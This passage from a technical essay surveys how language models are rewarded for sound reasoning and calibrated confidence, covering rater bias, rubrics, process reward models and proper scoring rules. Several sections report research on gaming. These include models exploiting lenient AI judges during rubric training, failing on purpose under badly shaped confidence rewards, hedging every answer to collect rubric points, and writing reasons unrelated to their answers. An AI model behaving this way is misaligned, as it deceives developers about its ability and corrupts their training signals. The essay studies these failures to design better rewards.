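Warning raters about hindsight bias is easy, but it doesn't seem to work well. Hugh and Dekker report that in experiments with simulated cases, simply urging evaluators to avoid the bias was not effective, while asking them to consider other possible outcomes was more successful. They suggest that an expert reviewing an alleged misdiagnosis could list alternative diagnoses and explain why each might have been correct. A rater who knows that the bank cut its rate could likewise write down why the bank might have left it unchanged.

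Even this method may work less well with judges than with juries. Mock jurors also became less biased when researchers asked them to consider how their verdict would affect the defendant's life and career, but this approach has no obvious equivalent for a language model. Hugh and Dekker conclude that debiasing methods are relatively ineffective, though they still favour teaching experts and judges about the biases.

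Their review concentrates on hindsight bias. Warning people against outcome bias is further complicated because many of them, including most participants in the replication, think outcomes should count. Telling language models to judge a decision by what was known beforehand also had only a partial effect in Nakayashiki's experiment.

Raters' written reasons can help developers find labels to recheck. Hugh and Dekker note that negligence reports often contain the phrase "it should have been obvious", which two researchers on human error consider diagnostic of hindsight bias. A developer could search the reasons for such phrases and send the pairs where they appear to raters who don't know the outcome.

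### Published rules on uncertainty

Instructions can affect how raters treat hedges as well as outcomes. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility and suspected that this changed how they treated hedges. It also told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, but usually to put truthfulness first in the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions also warned against false uncertainty. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise rather than answer "It's not totally clear".

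All 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. That doesn't show that they followed the rules on uncertainty, and OpenAI did not report testing separately whether they did.

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", with more caution when the stakes are high. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

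One example is a request for a word's MD5 hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. The hash of "hello" is widely published, so a model that remembers it should state it plainly. Adding "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor fault. For "gremlin", the model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A wrong hash breaks the rule even with "I believe", but it is worse without a hedge.

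The ranking matches the one that Fein and colleagues proposed, with "no answer" added in the middle. It also favours lucky unhedged predictions if raters apply it after the event. But OpenAI lists predictions among the cases where uncertainty is unavoidable, so a rater who follows the whole section before the event should expect the answer to hedge.

Another rule, which may matter more for calibration, is that models should use phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" instead of percentages unless a user or developer asks for numbers. Judging by the sports studies, raters may penalise "I'm not sure" more than a percentage. Such phrases also give raters no number to compare with the outcome.

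OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The second added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well OpenAI's models follow the document, using 596 prompts that covered all its policy sections. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response complied if its median score was at least 6. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These overall figures don't show how well the models followed the rules on uncertainty, and they don't cover human raters.

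Part of Guo and Wolfe's method could be adapted for raters, however. To check their grading criteria, they wrote hypothetical responses that people labelled as compliant or not, then examined every case where the criteria led to a different label. A developer could agree on the right labels for a set of hedged and unhedged answers, mix those answers into raters' ordinary work and count how often raters' choices match the labels.

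### An audit of outcome and tone

An experiment can measure how much outcomes and tone affect a group of raters. The auditor collects many pairs of answers about events the raters are unlikely to know about. Each pair has a test answer and a fixed rival. For the central bank, the test answer might give a 70% chance of a cut and the rival 40%. The best pairs are those on which raters who don't know the outcome split about evenly.

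The auditor then randomly varies the reported outcome and the wording of the test answer. Half the raters of each pair are told that the bank cut its rate, and half that it held. Within each half, some raters see the test answer with "I think a cut is likely" and others see it with "a cut is clearly coming". The reasons, the 70% and the rival answer stay the same. Some of the reported outcomes will be false, so the auditor should use invented events or tell raters the truth afterwards, and should keep the labels out of training.

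Raters also need to see all the evidence behind both answers. Otherwise they could reasonably take a bad outcome as a sign that an answer had missed something.

Here are some invented results, giving the share of raters who prefer the test answer.

| | Hedged wording | Confident wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank cuts** | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| **Bank holds** | 45% | 47% | 46% |
| **Average** | 50% | 54% | |

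The outcome effect is 12 percentage points (58% − 46%), and the tone effect is 4 points (54% − 50%). Confident wording adds 6 points after a cut but only 2 after a hold, which would suggest that raters reward confidence more when it proves right.

How many judgements does this take? Suppose the auditor wants to detect a shift from 50% to 55%. That sounds small, but with β, the strength of the tuning penalty, at 0.1, it could multiply the odds of the favoured wording by about seven. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power), the number of judgements needed per condition is

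2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no choice near 50%. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a 10-point shift would take a quarter as many judgements, about 390 per condition.

The design uses every judgement twice, once to compare outcomes and once to compare wordings, so 3,140 judgements (785 in each of the four combinations) are enough to test both effects. To test whether the effect of tone depends on the outcome, the auditor would need about 12,560 judgements to detect a 5-point difference between the effect of tone after a cut and after a hold.

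These figures assume that judgements are independent. If each rater makes m judgements under the same condition, and any two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each condition needs about 3,060 judgements. Giving each rater a mix of conditions, on different pairs, reduces the problem because the rater's general habits then affect all conditions alike. Judgements about the same pair are also correlated, so using 200 pairs is much better than using ten.

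The auditor could also add a group that is not told the outcome, as Plaum and colleagues did. Keeping 1,570 judgements for each of the three conditions would bring the total to 4,710.

A developer can also use the audit to test a remedy, such as making raters record their choice before they see the outcome. Half the raters would follow the old procedure and half the new one. To detect a fall in the outcome effect from 10 points to 5, the developer would need about 6,280 independent judgements under each procedure.

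## Grading the reasoning with rubrics and step-by-step checks

Hiding the outcome stops raters from rewarding luck, but they still judge whole answers and can respond to tone. Rewarding the reasoning itself is more direct. If a grader checks whether the reasons in each central-bank answer support its number, the 95% answer should lose regardless of what the bank does in March.

Graders can mark a solution one step at a time, which is called process supervision, or check the whole answer against a rubric. Researchers developed process supervision on mathematics, where a step is usually either right or wrong.

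### Marking each step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write solutions to GSM8K problems with one step on each line. Human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained false information or if no one could reach the right answer without undoing that step. All steps before the marked one were labelled "correct", and the marked step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

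They used these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts after each step the probability that all the steps so far are correct. Suppose it predicts 0.97, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.28 for a solution with four steps. The drop to 0.30 points to a mistake in step three, and the last number can serve as the score for the whole solution. If a reward model scores each step separately instead, the developer has to combine the scores. Multiplying them penalises long solutions. For example, four scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.66, while taking the lowest gives 0.9.

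To use the scores in training, Uesato and colleagues had the language model write 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this until the model reached an answer. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions. They also used reward models to choose among 96 finished solutions without training the model further.

The table shows how often each method gave a wrong final answer and how often its right answers relied on at least one faulty step.

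| Training method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, with solutions chosen by a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, with solutions chosen by a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

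The first two methods gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but the model trained only on final answers reasoned badly much more often. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model correctly answered 12 after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

A reward model trained only on final answers did nearly as well as one trained on step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning reaches a good result more often. For example, both central-bank answers predict a cut, so a reward model can't learn from the outcome which one had better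 reasons.

*PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing that checking each step on its own improves mathematical reasoning. Their 2023 study used 800,000 human labels and the harder MATH problem set. Process supervision did significantly better than outcome supervision, and the process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems.

Collecting step labels from humans is slow and expensive, so many developers now generate the labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer.

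Scoring a step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer makes the score depend on the outcome again. If a model makes a false step but still reaches the right answer in eight of ten continuations, perhaps because it remembers the answer, the false step gets a score of 0.8.

### Lucky solutions in mathematics

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where Qwen3-4B, a small model trained with verifiable rewards, reached right answers through unsound reasoning. It sorts these failures into six kinds.

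| Kind of failure | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Cancelling" the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralising | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the right answer after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
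| Errors that don't matter | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The researchers suspected that miracle steps come partly from memory, so they had the model give 64 candidate answers to each problem without any working. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, and for 63% of those where it had produced other kinds of unsound solution. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The result fits memorisation but doesn't prove it, since the model might also have used clues in the question to narrow down the candidates.

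Larger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 questions where all of the small model's right answers had relied on unsound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers did too, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These questions were chosen because they tend to produce lucky solutions, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower. Both models date from 2025.

To penalise such solutions, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem. The rubrics required, for example, that a solution check the conditions for an operation or justify a general rule with more than a few cases. Gemini then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a small reward model to reproduce its scores. They used this model's score instead of the usual check of the final answer.

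Each trained model attempted every AIME 2024 problem 1,024 times. The model trained on final answers reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of problems, but it reached the right answer with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. The model trained with rubric rewards did so on about 84% and 62.6%, respectively. The number of miracle steps in the researchers' tests fell from 175 to 50.

Some of this improvement may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from using a rubric. In the final tests, Gemini also judged whether the reasoning was sound, but people who checked its verdicts found them generally accurate and not biased towards the rubric-trained model. The reward model was less reliable, as 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

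Final answers can still be useful alongside such grades. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, reports that one project got better results by combining final-answer checks with rubric rewards than by using either alone.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Many useful answers have no final number to check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model on open-ended questions in medicine and science. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

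During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded them. Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of computing the reward. In the first, the judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one gets 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall, but its scores are harder to explain.

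They tested the method on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*). An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the maximum it could earn and limited to the range from 0 to 1.

One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. In one conversation, a user demands a definite cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. An answer earns five points for hedging appropriately and another five for responding to the request and recommending professional advice.

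The table shows average HealthBench scores after training with different rewards.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer helped nearly as much as a rubric, and using both worked best. Nobody has a reference answer for an open forecast, so the fairest comparison for forecasting is 23.9% versus 32.0%. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which gives rubric-trained models some advantage.

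Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same general criteria for every question, but these worked less well than criteria written for each question. Developers grading forecasts should therefore adapt the rubric to each event.

### A rubric for the central-bank forecast

Here is a short rubric for the February question, applied to three answers. The first two appeared earlier, and the third is a padded version of the 95% answer. It correctly says that the bank cut its rate in 14 of 20 similar situations, gives arguments on both sides, and adds that a bad inflation figure would change the forecast, but it still ends with 95%.

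| Criterion | Points available | 70% answer | 95% answer | Padded 95% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a base rate, meaning how often the bank cut in similar conditions | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives checkable evidence for and against a cut | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| States a probability that its reasons support | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Names what would change the forecast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7.5** | **0** | **7** |

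The 70% answer gets half marks for the base rate because it mentions only one earlier case. These marks don't change when the bank announces its decision, so the lucky answer gets no credit for turning out to be right.

The padded answer scores almost as well as the 70% answer, although its number is 25 points too high. It contains useful evidence, and a careful reader could work out that 14 in 20 is 70%. Training would still favour correcting the number, because the corrected answer would score 10, but only if the judge notices that 95% doesn't follow from the reasons.

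A developer could give the number more weight by multiplying the scores instead of adding them. If the third criterion gives a factor between 0 and 1 and the other marks are written as a fraction of seven points, the 70% answer scores 4.5/7 = 0.64 and the padded answer scores zero.

To grade the third criterion, the developer could have graders estimate the probability themselves, as in the previous section, but using only the answer's reasons, with its stated probability hidden. Graders also need to check the facts, since a model could invent the 14 in 20 figure. *PRO-Step* trains a process reward model for a similar task, checking the logic of each step and whether the retrieved documents support it.

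### When judges credit what isn't there

AI judges often award marks for things an answer doesn't contain, and models learn to exploit this during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they asked three leading models to check the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit.

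With the weak judge on medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while its training score kept rising.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, assumed it had said something it only hinted at, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Such a judge might accept "the bank has faced similar conditions before" as a base rate.

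Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, measured the problem by taking 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and deleting everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When the researchers instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the judges credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content therefore lowered the pass rate by only 11 points more than deleting general statements did.

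Their fix has the judge give three marks for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports that content. The lowest mark becomes the score for that criterion. For example, if a vague remark about past rate cuts gets 0.9 for satisfying the base-rate criterion but 0.1 for containing a base rate, the answer scores 0.1.

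The full method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to requirements the model often misses. It raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric. It gained about 3 points on the hardest part of HealthBench.

As another defence, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random during training. It also suggests comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps, since a growing gap is a sign that the model is exploiting the weaker judge.

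Better judges don't help if the rubric leaves something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses results from Mahmoud and colleagues. Even with the stronger training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The survey notes that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including particular content. The trained model met more criteria by writing longer answers with more claims, but factual correctness and relevance declined.

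The forecasting rubric has the same weakness, because three of its four criteria reward including something. A developer could subtract points for false claims and irrelevant arguments.

### Whether graders agree

A grade is useful for training only if it depends more on the answer than on who graded it. Graders disagree even on school maths. For the model that Uesato and colleagues trained only on final answers, at least one of the two human graders found a faulty step in 31.7% of right answers, but both found one in only 7.9%. The 19.8% in the table is the average of those two figures. For the best model, the two graders never found a fault in the same solution, so its 3.4% comes entirely from solutions they disagreed on.

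Medical answers are harder to grade. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each about whether an answer met one criterion. Most answers had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two graders who said yes at random that often would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore disagreed nearly two-thirds as often as chance would produce.

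Differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' judgements. Missing information mattered more, with physicians disagreeing 28.0% of the time when a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguous. When the information was complete but the medical question itself was uncertain, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%).

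This is encouraging for forecasting, where the outcome is uncertain even if graders have all the evidence. It suggests that graders could still agree on whether an answer handled the uncertainty well, particularly if they had the file of evidence described in the previous section. Criteria about hedging also had the lowest disagreement (19.2%) of the seven groups that Borgohain and Mariathas compared. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

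Using several graders helps. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another study in which clinicians' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.43, meaning that about 43% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the answers. If that figure applies to a single grader, the reliability of an average of k graders is

0.43k / (1 + 0.43(k − 1))

This gives 0.69 for three graders and 0.79 for five. Averaging removes only errors that differ from one grader to another, so five graders who all like confident wording will reliably reward it.

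### Whether better reasoning means better forecasts

Even a reliable grade might measure good writing rather than good forecasting. The evidence described earlier is mixed, and Chai and colleagues compared sound and faulty research runs on too few questions to settle this.

A simple calculation shows how many questions such a test needs. Suppose one set of forecasts always says 70% and another always says 95%, and the true chance is always 70%. The exaggerated forecasts have a Brier score that is worse by 0.0625 on average, but the difference on any one question varies with a standard deviation of about 0.23. An 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level takes about

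(2.8 × 0.23 / 0.0625)² ≈ 106

independent questions. Most reasoning errors distort a forecast by less than 25 points, so a realistic test would need many more.

Related experiments on accountability test whether people forecast better when they have to justify their methods or their results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But accountability for reasoning led people to share more useful knowledge with others, and accountability for both combined some of the benefits.

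This is evidence against grading only the reasoning when outcomes are available. But the forecasters answered many questions, so luck had more chance to average out than it does in a single rating.

Some decisions never produce a clear outcome or have an agreed right answer. For these, Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes measuring whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other. The standard is expected utility, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by the probability the agent gives it, added up over all the results. The chance that the agent chooses an option is proportional to

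exp(α × expected utility)

where α measures how closely its choices follow the standard. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random. If two options have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.5, an agent with α = 10 chooses the better one 88% of the time, and as α grows it approaches 100%.

Estimating α requires no record of how the decisions turned out. But an agent can be perfectly consistent but badly informed. If a model believes that a relaxed governor makes a cut 95% likely, and always bets accordingly, its choices fit the standard as well as those of a careful forecaster. Helzner also found that it is hard to separate an agent's beliefs from its values using its choices under uncertainty, at least with realistic amounts of data. The method could show whether a model acts on a stated probability of 70%, but not whether that probability was reasonable.

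### Hidden reasoning, needless hedging and cost

A model may write reasons that satisfy the grader without using them to reach its answer. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that written steps don't necessarily reflect the model's internal computation, and miracle steps suggest that the two can differ. Rewarding the steps could make this worse. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit quirks of the process reward model without reasoning any better.

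Written reasons are still useful if they are sound, because a reader can check them whether or not they produced the answer. A developer can also test whether they affected the answer. Fan and Yoon pair each training question with a copy in which one relevant fact is different. For the central bank, the copy might say that inflation has risen for four months instead of fallen. If the model says that falling inflation is its main reason but still gives 70% on the changed question, that reason probably had little effect on the number. The test is harder to pass when the stated reasons didn't affect the answer, though passing doesn't prove that the written account is complete.

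Another objection is that rubrics can reward unnecessary hedging. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* points out that a model can meet a safety criterion by adding a standard disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor. If a rubric gives five points for hedging when the evidence is unclear and has no penalty for hedging when the evidence is clear, a model scores highest by hedging every answer.

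Subtracting five points for a needless hedge would change this, because hedging would then raise the expected score only when the model thinks the evidence is more likely to be unclear than clear. Specific criteria also help, since a stock phrase can satisfy "expresses uncertainty" more easily than "names the missing fact that would most change the answer". Forecasts can also be checked by scoring the stated probabilities against many outcomes, because a model that answers 50% to every question will score badly.

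Grading reasoning also takes more work than checking answers. Uesato and colleagues estimate that a final answer requires one to four tokens of human-written text per problem, while a full solution requires hundreds. Grading 16 answers to a question against 10 rubric criteria takes 160 separate decisions. A judge that marks all of an answer's criteria at once, as in *Rubric Dropout*, needs only 16 calls.

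Much of the cost depends on who writes the rubrics and which model applies them. In the HealthBench experiment, AI-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as physicians' rubrics. Mang and colleagues needed one call to Gemini per problem to write a rubric, and estimate that having it score every step of ten solutions directly would have taken about 200 calls. Using a cheaper judge is a riskier way to save money. GPT-4o-mini costs substantially less to run than GPT-OSS-120B, but it wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria.

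## Scoring stated probabilities against many outcomes

A rubric keeps luck out of the reward by excluding outcomes. Developers can instead use so many outcomes that luck averages out. The model states a probability for each event, and once the outcome is known, a program applies a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. No rater takes part, so raters' outcome bias and preference for confident wording can't affect the reward.

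Scoring stated probabilities works only with enough questions. The previous section compared a forecaster who always says 70% with one who always says 95%, on independent questions where the true chance is 70%. After one question, the 95% forecaster has the better Brier score 70% of the time. After ten questions, that forecaster is still ahead 15% of the time, and after 54 questions, about 2% of the time.

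With a standard deviation of about 0.23 per question, the average gap of 0.0625 in their Brier scores reaches two standard errors when the number of questions is

(2 × 0.23 / 0.0625)² ≈ 54

The earlier figure of 106 questions was higher because it is the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With 54 questions, the chance is only about 50%.

Smaller exaggerations take far more data to detect. If the true chance is q and one forecaster overstates it by d, detecting this at two standard errors takes 16q(1 − q)/d² questions. For a forecaster who says 75% when the chance is 70%, that is about 1,340 questions. Questions that share a cause each provide less evidence, since one surprising inflation figure can settle a dozen forecasts about interest rates.

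### A reward for correctness and confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to questions with a right answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. It scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its reward is that score minus the squared difference between c and that score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c².

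If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so its expected reward is p². The table shows the expected rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
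| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The combined reward also favours the answer most likely to be correct, because p² rises with p. A model that states its probabilities honestly gets an average of 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

The point for correctness is essential because, with the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by answering every question wrong and stating zero confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, would earn −0.21 on average.

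Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules can replace the squared penalty if they are bounded, but the logarithmic rule is unbounded. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Suppose a question is so hard that the model has a 1% chance of being right and states that probability. A right answer earns one point for correctness and loses 4.6 for low confidence, for a total of −3.6, which is worse than the −0.01 it would get for a wrong answer.

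The problem extends beyond very hard questions. At a 50% chance of being correct, an honest answer scores −0.19 on average under this rule, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no stated confidence. The break-even chance is about 65%. Awarding five points for a correct answer would lower the break-even chance to about 2%, but no fixed award eliminates the problem, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

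### Results on questions with known answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets of questions.

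| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. It also made the confidence more informative. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, while after ordinary training the figure was 50%, no better than chance. In training on mathematics, the combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was about 73% with either reward.

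Most of the improvement came from the combined reward rather than from the uncertainty analysis the model also learned to write before stating a number. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

A developer could instead train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. In this experiment, that method nearly matched the combined reward on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and did slightly worse than the combined reward on the other sets, with an error of 0.24. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) call for similar comparisons in forecasting, with the same data, model and computing budget for both methods.

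An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy without losing accuracy along the way. Ma and colleagues, whose mathematics experiments appeared earlier, saw accuracy fall under a single combined reward. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the separate rewards in their method as a response to this conflict between accuracy and calibration.

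### When failing on purpose pays

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to fail on purpose. It sets three conditions for a reward that a model can't game in this way. Higher confidence must earn more on right answers and less on wrong ones, honest confidence must earn the most on average, and the reward for honest confidence must rise with the chance of being right.

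The reward proposed by Damani and colleagues meets all three, but it would fail the third if its confidence penalty were doubled. A model that honestly states its probability p of being correct would then earn an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever it has less than a 50% chance of being correct. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed.

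| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Combined reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Combined, penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared penalty alone | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up on questions it was likely to get wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty and the logarithmic one both reduced accuracy to about zero at every level of difficulty. On another set, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, so training doesn't always lead a model to exploit a flaw in the reward.

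In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is less worrying than it sounds because many users would prefer that to a confident error. But if the model had a 40% chance of being right and could have said so, answering "Unknown" left users without a useful guess.

Developers can use the logarithmic rule if they limit its penalty. Tan and colleagues found no sign of gaming when they shrank the penalty to about a fifth of its size. They also suggest keeping stated confidence between about 0.5% and 99.5%, which closes the remaining loophole for very hard questions.

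Rewards that meet all three conditions can still differ in which mistakes they penalize more. Under the combined reward, a model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.0625 on average whether it says 95% or 45%. Another of the tested rewards gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Saying 70% still earns the most on average, but saying 95% now loses 0.29 and saying 45% only 0.07. Models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident, which a developer of a medical chatbot might want. However, on one set of mathematics problems, the second reward cut accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%.

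### Training only the stated confidence

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids the incentive to fail on purpose by scoring the confidence after the model has written its answer. It uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Just before the model writes a percentage, ConfTuner reads the probability the model gives to each number from 0 to 100 and computes the average Brier score, weighted by those probabilities.

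Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90% or 50%. The loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53, and training reduces it by making the model more likely to write lower numbers. Over many right and wrong answers, the loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right.

Training on HotpotQA cut Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 on that dataset, and from 0.28 to 0.11 on average across five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less. Its error fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on HotpotQA and stayed at 0.13 on school maths.

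Supervised training is possible here because the developer knows whether each answer was right and can compute the loss for every percentage the model might have written. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that training directly on a proper scoring rule has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, but without the noise. ConfTuner doesn't teach the model to answer better, though, so a developer who also wants that needs a second kind of training.

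### Forecasters trained on real events

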